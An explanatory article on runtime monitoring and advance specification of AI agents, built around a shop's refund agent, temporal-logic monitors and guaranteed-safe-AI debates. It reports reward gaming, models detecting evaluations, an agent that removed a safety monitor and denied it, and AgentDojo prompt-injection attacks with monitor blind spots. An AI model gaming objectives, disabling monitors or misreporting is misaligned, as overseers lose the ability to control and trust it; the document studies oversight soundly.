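# Runtime monitoring and advance specification of AI systems

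## What do monitoring at runtime and specifying in advance mean?

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates and judging whether it behaves as it should. Advance specification means stating what a system must or must not do before it operates, so that its builders can design it to meet those requirements and check it against them afterwards. Engineers have long used both for the software in cars and power plants. Both now matter for AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account.

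Builders of AI agents have a practical reason to ask how far monitoring can replace specification. Developers train a language model on data rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and the result lacks the guarantees that engineers can give for an aircraft, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a brief on AI safety. Monitoring is attractive if nobody can establish before release that such a system will behave as intended, but whether it is a sound substitute for specification depends on what each practice can establish.

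### A refund agent with four requirements

Suppose a shop hands its refunds to an AI agent built on a language model. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, consults the shop's policy, and then pays a refund, declines it or passes the case to a member of staff. The shop has four requirements:

1. The agent pays no refund above $500 before a person approves it.
2. The agent eventually answers every request.
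3. Customers with the same case get the same decision.
4. The agent treats customers considerately.

Each of these is a specification in the broad sense, a statement made before the system runs of what it must or must not do. Some are much easier to check than others. An auditor with the payment and approval records can check whether any refund already paid followed the $500 rule. The promise of an eventual answer has no deadline, so an agent that has left a request unanswered for days has not yet broken it. To find unequal treatment, someone has to compare two customers' cases and decide that they match. Two sensible people can read the same chat and disagree about whether the agent was considerate.

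### Events, traces, properties and verdicts

The most exact vocabulary comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks whether a run of a system satisfies a formally stated property. The field grew out of a workshop that began in 2001. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, starts from the event, which is any observation about the system that someone has chosen to record. A trace is the sequence of events recorded in one run. For the refund agent, a run is the handling of one request, and a short trace might consist of the request, an order lookup, an approval of $620 and a payment of $620.

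The choice of which events to log limits which rules a monitor can check. If the shop's log records payments but not approvals, a monitor that reads only this log cannot check the $500 rule.

A property is a condition that a trace satisfies or violates. Mathematically, it is the set of traces that satisfy the condition. A trace e₁, e₂, …, eₙ satisfies the $500 rule if, for every position i where the agent pays a refund of more than $500, a person approves that refund at an earlier position j < i. The trace above satisfies the rule. Swapping its last two events would violate the rule, even though the same person would approve the same refund. The requirement of equal decisions does not fit this definition because it relates several traces to one another. Bartocci and colleagues call such conditions hyperproperties.

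They also separate a property from its specification, the text that describes it. One property can have many specifications, since an engineer may describe either the behaviour to allow or the behaviour to forbid. In an ambiguous language such as English, it can be unclear which property a sentence describes. Suppose the agent owes a customer $900 and pays two refunds of $450 each. The formula above permits this, but the shop's owner may well have meant to forbid it. Bartocci and colleagues note that most work in their field does not distinguish properties from specifications. This is harmless when the specification is a formula, but it seems riskier for AI agents, which receive much of their instruction in ordinary prose.

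*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The verdict can be satisfied, violated or not yet decided. The third is necessary because the monitor reads only the part of the run that has already happened, and the rest may still change the answer.

For AI systems, the word "monitor" covers more than such devices. A second AI model that reads the agent's messages is a runtime monitor, and so is a shop assistant who skims the chats each evening, although computer scientists would not call the assistant's work runtime verification. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring more broadly still, as any type of measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working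 operation. Its six categories cover whether the system still functions as intended, whether its service is reliable, human factors, security, legal compliance, and the system's large-scale effects on people. A company that says it monitors its AI may therefore mean that it checks every payment or that it surveys users once a year.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

There are three main ways to check a system against a specification, and they differ in which runs they cover.

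Proof covers all runs of a model, which here means a mathematical description of the system, not an AI model. In model checking, the automatic form of proof, a program explores every state that the description can reach. L(S) is the set of traces that the described system S can produce, and P is the set of traces that the property allows. Model checking checks whether L(S) ⊆ P, meaning that every possible trace is allowed. Runtime verification checks whether a single observed trace w is allowed, or w ∈ P.

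The question about a single trace is much easier. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two questions for properties expressed as nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine. Deciding whether one set of traces lies inside another is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the known methods can take exponentially long. Deciding whether one trace belongs to a set is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means computers can solve it quickly. Model checking also often has a huge number of states to explore, a problem called state explosion, whereas a monitor needs to store only a finite history of one run.

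A proof can cover runs that have never happened. However, it applies only to a description of the system. The real implementation may differ from that description, and its surroundings may not behave as the proof assumed. Bollig (2026) points out in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, that this method can also raise false alarms. When engineers don't know how some part behaves, they write the description to allow a range of possible behaviors. Some of the resulting runs may be impossible in reality, and a violation found in one of those is a false alarm. For the refund agent, engineers could describe the payment software precisely and prove things about it, but nobody has a description of the language model that is both accurate and small enough to search.

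Testing runs the real agent on chosen cases before release. The shop might write 300 invented complaints, some for $499 and some for $501, and compare the agent's decisions with the ones it expects. This covers only cases that somebody thought of. Rao and colleagues add that controlled settings do not reproduce the dynamics of real use, and that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, so an agent that passes a test once may later fail the identical test. They also cite findings that some models detect evaluations, so these models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

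Monitoring checks a system's actual runs. It needs no description of the system's internals and no guess about what customers will write, so it can be used on a black box. However, it provides no information about runs that have not occurred. A year without a violation of the $500 rule shows that the agent kept the rule in that year's cases, but the next customer may write something that no earlier customer did. Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor built into the finished product amounts to "testing forever", which makes monitoring complete in a certain sense. This is true if the monitor checks every run, but the check happens during or after the run, when the customer may already have the money.

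How soon a monitor detects a violation depends on its design. Online monitoring judges events as they occur, and offline monitoring reviews records afterwards. An offline monitor usually has complete traces, can read them backwards as well as forwards, and does not slow the system down. But it detects violations late. The nightly review does not find Monday's unapproved $620 payment until Monday night. An online monitor has to work in small steps on an unfinished run, with little computing overhead. Some online monitors are synchronous, so the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it. Others run alongside the system and may lag behind. For the $500 rule, the shop would want a synchronous check before the payment, ideally one that can block it, although blocking goes beyond runtime verification in the strict sense. For equal decisions, the nightly review is probably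 better, because it can compare the whole day's cases.

### How AI safety researchers divided the work

In September 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, opened a blog on safety research. In its first post, announced by Vika (2018) in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, illustrate these categories with a robot vacuum cleaner. A specification problem is a gap between the goal that people intended and the behaviour that results, as when a robot rewarded for collecting dirt punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. If the robot breaks a vase, an object missing from its training data, the problem is one of robustness. Assurance concerns whether people can understand and control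 the robot, for example by switching it off safely.

Ortega and Maini place monitoring under assurance and treat it as a separate job from specifying what a system should do. The separation matters because a monitor that applies a faulty standard will give faulty results. In the vacuum cleaner example, a monitor that tracked only the amount of dirt collected would have reported excellent work.

The 2018 division had forerunners. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguishes verification, validity, security and control, and sums up control in the question "I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind, used only two categories, specification and robustness. They built a set of small simulated environments, each with a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that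 measures what the designers want. If the two functions differ, the problem is one of specification, and if they are the same but the agent still does badly, it is one of robustness. That scheme had no separate category for monitoring, which the 2018 division placed under assurance.

Later papers classified these terms differently. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Hendrycks and co-authors in 2022 listed monitoring as one of four main unsolved problems, alongside robustness. CSET kept DeepMind's three terms but described assurance as making a system easy for its human operators to analyse and understand. The current reference point is probably *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It places specification under development and monitoring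 under control, which it defines as watching a system after its creation and intervening where needed. It defines assurance as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires specification and verification. Because assurance included monitoring in 2018 and includes specification in 2026, anyone comparing documents from the two years should check which meaning each one uses.

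Specification and monitoring stayed in separate categories through all this renaming. The separation reflects how researchers organise their work, but it doesn't show whether either could do the other's task.

### Three claims

The strongest claim is that monitoring replaces specification. The shop would release its agent with little or nothing written down, watch it, and correct whatever looks wrong. Runtime verification can sometimes remove the need to show before release that the agent meets a requirement, but someone still has to write the requirement down, because without the $500 rule the monitor has nothing to compare the trace with. Evidence that monitors can stand in for proofs therefore supports only a weaker claim, which is easy to confuse with replacement. A defender of replacement needs a monitor that works without a written requirement, such as an experienced manager who recognises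 a bad refund on sight.

A more modest claim is that monitoring supplements specification. The shop writes its requirements, checks what it can before release, and uses monitors to catch the rest. Most of the formal literature tends toward this view. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a complement to proof. They say it can confirm that the real implementation meets its requirements, test a proof's assumptions about the system's environment, and double-check proved properties when safety is at stake. Bollig writes that runtime verification "does not replace offline analysis", because engineers use that analysis to build the monitors. But his remark is about formal models and has little bearing on a manager who reads chats.

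The remaining claim is that monitoring can cover what cannot be specified in advance. The shop would write the $500 rule exactly and have someone judge from actual conversations whether treatment was considerate. Leucker and Schallhart offer a partial precedent, since they treat runtime verification as an alternative to proof when a system includes library code whose source is unavailable. But the monitor in that case still checks a written property. The claim about considerate treatment is stronger, because it assumes that an observer can judge an actual case better than anyone could have defined the standard beforehand.

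The $500 rule is evidence against the view that monitoring can replace advance specification, because the shop knows the rule before release and the first violation already costs money. The shop may never finish specifying considerate treatment, which weakens the view that monitoring only supplements a finished specification. How far monitoring can replace specification therefore depends largely on how many of the shop's wishes resemble the $500 rule and how many resemble considerate treatment.

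## Can the desired properties of an AI system be fully specified in advance?

Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that current certification regimes for safety-critical software require correct and complete specifications before operation, and argue that AI systems do not fit the assumption that engineers can write them. There are four obstacles. For some learned components, the right answer is defined only by examples. Some environments contain more situations than anyone can list. Some values are vague or disputed. And a system can sometimes meet its stated objective in a way nobody intended. These obstacles call for different remedies, so a developer who overcomes one may still face the others.

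### Components whose right answer nobody has defined

Formal verification needs three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry label in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016): a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to verify (Φ). The verifier outputs "yes" or "no", and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run in which the system violates Φ. Φ is easy to write for a program that sorts numbers. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. This defines the right answer for every input, including untested ones.

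Seshia and colleagues contrast such cases with a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and ask what its specification could be. "Report a human when the image shows a human" restates the task without giving a way to determine from the pixels whether a report is correct. People can label a million images, but those examples don't settle whether a cyclist half hidden by a van counts as a pedestrian. Rueß and Burton observe that data-driven AI is particularly successful at tasks that are difficult or impossible to specify concisely, such as translation. The lack of a concise specification is therefore often the reason for using machine learning.

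Engineers can still state partial requirements. One is resilience, which requires the network to give the same or a similar output for an image x and every image x′ that differs from x by less than a small amount ε. This requirement is exact, but a network can satisfy it without classifying images correctly, for example by labeling every image "tree".

As a remedy, Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead of the learned part. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is straightforward to write without referring to machine learning. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a software toolkit built on this idea, and *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applies it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft on the ground. A neural network in TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far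 the plane is from the runway's centreline. The paper's example requirement is that the plane should not be more than 2.5 metres off the line for more than 10 time steps, which can be written without defining a correct reading of an image.

Rueß and Burton also derive a requirement for the learned part from the requirement for the whole. Let S now stand for the set of safe situations. The "weakest precondition" of the controller, wp(controller)(S), is the set of all perceptions on which the controller acts safely. The learned part must therefore satisfy perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x ∈ S. The network may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian, as long as the car brakes safely either way.

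This works well where the safe outcome is easy to define. It still depends on perception, since a car cannot check its distance from an object it has not detected. The refund agent's $500 rule is already a requirement on the whole system and needs no definition of a good reply. Considerate treatment is also a requirement on the whole system, but it remains undefined.

### Environments that nobody can list

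An exact specification Φ is of limited use for proof without an adequate model of the environment, E. In the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, engineers know the exact interface between the system and its environment, and can let the environment do anything within stated limits. Seshia and colleagues argue that this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to define all the variables that matter, let alone model every way they can behave. A model in which any nearby car may swerve at any moment is also likely to raise too many false alarms to be useful.

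Car makers have tried to close the gap by collecting driving scenarios, real and simulated. Rueß and Burton doubt that anyone can tell when the collection is large enough. They cite a fatal crash that resulted from a rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A list of scenarios could contain each of these factors and still omit the combination.

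In such cases, writing the requirement is easier than knowing when the system will meet it. Torfah and colleagues say that the requirements on autonomous systems are typically well understood and easy to formalise, but the environmental conditions under which the system will be correct are not fully known. The 2.5-metre limit is clear, for example, but TaxiNet's accuracy may depend on rain, the time of day or skid marks on the runway. Seshia and colleagues suggest finding assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for Φ and having the system monitor them as it runs, so that the proof and the monitor depend on each other.

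The refund agent's environment includes anything a customer can type. The shop can't list every possible message, but it doesn't need to for the $500 rule, as long as ordinary payment software checks for approval regardless of what the customer has written.

### Vague and disputed values

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the requirement would need a very detailed model of the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. "Harm" is also vague, and even people who know all the facts would sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

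People can disagree about a value even when it can be expressed as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss how safe self-driving cars should be. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and cars ten times safer than human drivers would cut this to 320. Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, called that ratio "nowhere near good enough", because the public would regard 320 deaths caused by driverless cars as a disaster. Someone who only counts lives might accept the cars at once. A specification needs a figure for the required level of safety, and engineers cannot derive it from facts about cars. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine such criteria. This is reasonable, but deliberation may not produce agreement.

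### Objectives that a system meets in unintended ways

People often respond to a vague value by measuring something close to it. The shop can't define considerate treatment, so it might tell the agent to maximise the ratings customers give after each chat. The agent could then raise its ratings by approving refunds that the policy forbids.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy may track harm closely in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system optimises the proxy. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems that are strong at optimisation or planning. This obstacle tends to grow as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable agent is more likely to discover, for example, that generous refunds earn five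 stars.

Learning the objective from human behaviour doesn't reliably solve the problem. Most sources of data cannot identify a single reward function, even with infinite data, so two objectives can fit everything observed so far and still imply different actions in a new case. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because complete satisfaction relieves the pressure to optimise. Once the agent has obtained approval for a $620 refund, it gains nothing by doing more to meet that requirement, whereas an agent maximising a rating can nearly always try to raise it further. They add that an AI system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal in the intended way, so a perfect specification would still not guarantee good behaviour.

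### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors nevertheless argue that developers of powerful AI should provide quantitative guarantees of safety. They consider testing alone too weak. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

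Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model is necessary because most effects people care about happen outside the computer. Without it, a verifier could show that a DNA synthesiser rejects certain orders, but not that its products are harmless.

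Each component is graded on a scale. For the specification, the scale runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a text in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of handwritten formal rules for limited properties, and level 4 combines logic with neural networks that represent human concepts. A level 4 rule might say "never hit a pedestrian" and rely on a trained network to identify pedestrians. The rule's logic would be exact, but its reliability would depend on how well the network represents the concept of a pedestrian.

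The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe relative to the model for n steps. The policy should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only about 37% for 10,000. An agent that runs for months would need an extremely accurate model.

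### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool guaranteed that internal bugs would not make the programs fail, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the tool did not address the remaining 80%.

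Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to start such a simulation of the body are also missing. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology. He supports building formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

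One reader replied to Dickson that checking a narrower claim does not require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that is a much smaller task than proving arbitrary DNA harmless. This reply seems right, but the narrower claim guarantees much less, because a list of forbidden pathogens does not cover a dangerous virus that nobody has listed.

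Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence, which is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs an accurate forecast along only one chosen path, while a guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of everything the system might do. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

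Progress in automated proof would help mainly with the verifier. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which an automated method turned a neural network that had learned addition into Python code, and a formal proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. The specification was easy in this case because everyone agrees on what addition is. Dickson's example of misinformation is harder to specify because a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a faster prover would not settle whether that counts as misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specification too, by suggesting candidates and finding cases in which two of them differ. People would still have to resolve the disagreements this exposed.

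### What safety engineers demand

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an older standard, which they call the dependability perspective. It requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are, how its builders have eliminated or reduced them, and how anyone can be sure of this. Engineers first look for hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of harm. They change the design to remove or limit each one, and derive requirements from the result. They must then show that the specifications capture the requirements, that the implementation meets the specifications, and that any leftover parts do no unacceptable harm. An assurance case sets out the claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them.

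All this work is needed because testing alone would take too long. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Testing would therefore take around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

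Observation is far more informative when engineers already understand the system. If they are 95% confident that their methods have left no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. They can test for 10⁴ hours, release a few systems with confidence that the next 10⁵ hours will be free of failure, and use the first year's experience to justify the second. Watching the system in operation contributes to aviation safety, but it builds on assurance work done before release.

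Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding infeasible for machine learning, and warn that systems built with machine learning may not qualify for this tenfold gain. A year of good conduct by the refund agent is therefore weaker evidence than the same record from an autopilot. They recommend trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler "guards", ideally ones that engineers can assure by conventional means. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which aims to assure the AI itself. They accept that many systems need both, because guards often rely on AI to perceive their surroundings.

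Even under the dependability perspective, specifications can be imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby say that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and that engineers sometimes discover new hazards during implementation and have to revise the requirements. Identifying the assumptions about the environment is often the most error-prone part of the process. Aviation relies on specifications that are very good but open to revision.

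### A written specification that leaves room for judgment

Developers of language models mostly write their specifications in prose. A prominent example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, it belongs at level 2, a text in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is not formal in the sense used in logic.

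OpenAI once intended its Model Spec to cover all the reasons for which models should refuse a request, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address.

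OpenAI still uses rules alongside its values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the detailed guidance OpenAI retired was mostly about style, and that the company added guidance on context, oversight and side effects. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that the red lines are unchanged and that the chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail, is fundamentally the same.

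The new text addresses the gap between instructions and intentions. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from that person. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer writes on day 31 because the shop's website was down on day 30. A literal agent would refuse the refund, while a presumptuous one would grant it. The Spec probably favours an agent that points out the problem and asks a member of staff.

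Mowshowitz welcomes this passage but notes that the five values frequently conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This criticism is serious because a document that relies on judgment needs its examples to provide the guidance that exact rules would otherwise provide.

OpenAI's own tests point to a similar difficulty. OpenAI checks whether models comply with the Spec by using an AI grader with a short rubric for each test prompt. Under one rubric, an ideal response contains a single haiku and nothing else. The Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but OpenAI found that the rubrics made grading more accurate. Apparently, people could state more precisely what compliance meant once they had a particular prompt in front of them. But they did this during testing, so the finding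 doesn't show that the judgment has to wait until the system is in use.

Writing a value down also does not ensure that a system will act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### What developers can specify completely

Some requirements avoid most of these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. These requirements concern events that ordinary software or hardware can control, and they do not involve predicting what happens afterwards.

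Permissions are probably the clearest case. The shop can list the tools that its agent may use and the records that it may read, and forbid everything else. That last rule matters most because it covers actions that nobody thought of. The shop can deny the agent access to the payroll file without predicting why the agent might try to open it.

Spending limits are nearly as clear, although the wording needs care. The original $500 rule permitted two unapproved refunds of $450. The shop can close this gap by requiring that unapproved refunds paid to one account total no more than $500 in any 30-day period. This rule fully specifies the limit for an account but not for a person, since a customer may open a second account, and the shop would have to decide whether to track refunds by card or address as well.

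Physical envelopes set similar limits on movement. Rueß and Burton define a safety envelope S as a set of situations known to be safe. They require an emergency braking system EB to satisfy EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that if braking begins inside the envelope, the car must stay inside it. This condition is easy to state, but they concede that engineers still know little about how to construct envelopes systematically, and that envelopes have to change with road conditions and with what counts as acceptable risk. A fixed limit on a robot arm's speed is easier to set than a safe following distance on an icy road.

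Such limits restrict the damage an agent can do, but they don't define the job it is supposed to do. A refund agent that declined every request would stay within its permissions and budget but fail at its job.

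## How does a monitor reach a verdict on a running system?

The $500 rule is one of the limits that the shop can write down exactly, but someone still has to turn the English sentence into a program that can check payments. That means choosing the events the monitor will read, writing the rule as a formula about those events, and converting the formula into code that gives a verdict after each event. Computer scientists know how to automate the last step, but with AI agents, most of the difficulty lies in the first two steps.

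### From an English rule to a formula

Suppose the monitor handles one refund request at a time. For the $500 rule, it needs only two yes-or-no facts about each log entry: whether a person approved a refund ("approve") and whether the agent paid more than $500 ("large"). Logicians call such facts atomic propositions. Both are false for an order lookup. This simplification loses some information, because a monitor that reads only "large" cannot distinguish a $620 refund from a $6,000 one.

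Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The refund rule needs two symbols, ¬ for "not" and U for "until":

¬large U approve

In words, the agent pays no large refund until a person has approved one. Formally, "a U b" holds on a trace if b is true at some position and a is true at every position before it. This definition is slightly stricter than the shop intends, because it requires an approval eventually, and most requests never need one. A weaker version of "until" drops that requirement, but both versions produce the same monitor, because an approval that hasn't come yet may still come later.

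### Three verdicts

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, as if the system ran forever, but a monitor has only the events so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by considering every way in which the trace could continue. If u is the trace so far and φ is the formula, the verdict is:

- satisfied, if φ is true on every infinite continuation of u;
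- violated, if φ is false on every infinite continuation of u;
- undecided, in all other cases.

After a request and an order lookup, for example, the verdict is undecided, because the next event could be an approval or an unapproved payment.

Under this definition, the monitor reports a violation at the earliest event after which no continuation could satisfy the rule. A verdict of satisfied or violated is permanent, because later events only rule out some of the continuations that the verdict already covered. The verdict on a trace can therefore change at most once, from undecided to satisfied or violated, and for some properties it can never change.

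### The refund rule as an automaton

The monitor is an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads events. The refund rule needs three states, one for each verdict.

| Current state | Large refund | Approval | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Violated | Satisfied | Undecided |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

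The monitor starts in the undecided state. Suppose the agent receives a request, looks up the order, obtains approval for $620 and pays $620. The verdicts after the four events are undecided, undecided, satisfied and satisfied. If the payment comes before the approval, the verdicts are undecided, undecided, violated and violated. The late approval does not change the verdict. In both cases the monitor could stop after the third event. If the agent declines the request instead, the verdict remains undecided, which is harmless here.

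Engineers can generate these automata from the formula with a procedure by Bauer and colleagues. It first builds one automaton that accepts every infinite trace on which the formula is true, and another that accepts every infinite trace on which it is false. It then finds the states in each automaton from which some acceptable infinite trace is still possible. The two automata read the events side by side, and the verdict is undecided as long as both can still be in such a state. When the first no longer can, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the verdict is violated. When the second no longer can, the verdict is satisfied. For a formula with the same shape as the refund rule, the combined machine has four states, which a standard procedure reduces to three.

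In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but this seems to matter little in practice. In the journal version of the paper, Bauer and colleagues applied the method to a collection of real-world specifications, and almost all the resulting monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

However, the three-state monitor has a serious gap because it enters the satisfied state at the first approval and stays there. If a manager approves $620 and the agent then pays $620 and another $2,000 on the same request, the monitor reports no violation. The shop's original rule required approval of each large refund, but the formula uses the same proposition for every approval, so it doesn't link an approval to a particular refund.

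### How close a run came to violation

A verdict of "violated" also doesn't show how bad the violation was. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drone that must remain stable throughout its mission. If bad weather makes the take-off shaky, an LTL monitor reports a violation, and the verdict stays the same even if the drone flies smoothly afterwards. The paper uses a version of LTL with five truth values, which distinguishes a few lapses from constant failure.

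For measured quantities such as speed or distance, engineers commonly use signal temporal logic, which gives a number called robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate it. A positive number means the run satisfies the formula, a negative number means it violates the formula, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the number is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. "Always" takes the smallest value over a period, because the rule must hold at every moment, while "eventually" takes the largest, because the rule only has to hold once.

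The TaxiNet requirement, that the plane should not be more than 2.5 metres off the runway's centreline for more than 10 time steps, makes a good example. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the limit is two steps. Then every group of three consecutive readings must contain at least one within 2.5 metres. If the plane is 1.9, 2.8, 3.1 and 2.1 metres off the line, the margins are 0.6, −0.3, −0.6 and 0.4. There are two groups of three, so the robustness is:

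min( max(0.6, −0.3, −0.6), max(−0.3, −0.6, 0.4) ) = min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

The run satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.4 metres. A stricter rule that the plane must always stay within 2.5 metres would give the smallest of the four margins, −0.6 metres, which is a violation.

Tools such as the one in *RTAMT* (2020) build monitors that calculate robustness while the system runs. The refund shop could do this for its spending limit. If unapproved refunds to one account have reached $465 of the permitted $500, the $35 margin could trigger a warning before anyone breaks the rule. The approval rule has no such natural margin, because a person either approved the refund beforehand or did not.

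### Capturing what an AI agent does

A plane's position comes from a sensor, but the relevant events in an AI agent's work are spread across the messages it receives and writes, the tools it calls, the records it opens and the tasks it hands to other agents. A monitor can read these sources, but Ferrando (2026) warns in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that they are not equally good evidence. In particular, a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval. The shop's monitor should therefore take "approve" from the approval system's records, which the agent cannot write to, rather than from the chat.

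The monitor also needs enough detail to tell cases apart. Ferrando proves that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor with that view can always be right. For example, if the log omits case numbers, an approval for one customer's refund can look like an approval for another's. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, filtering irrelevant events out of the log can also make an old approval look recent enough to count.

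In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing events matter. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails. Their monitor used five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a deletion or a money transfer. On GPT-4o runs, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack.

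The false alarms came from AgentDojo's recordings, not from the logic. The recordings contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone. The monitor therefore treated every transfer as unapproved, and a keyword search for risky actions would have given the same verdicts.

A rule based on information that the recordings did contain worked better. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues flagged a transfer only if the recipient did not appear in earlier account data. The false positive rate fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. These false positive rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the rate also fell clearly across 700 harmless runs from many models.

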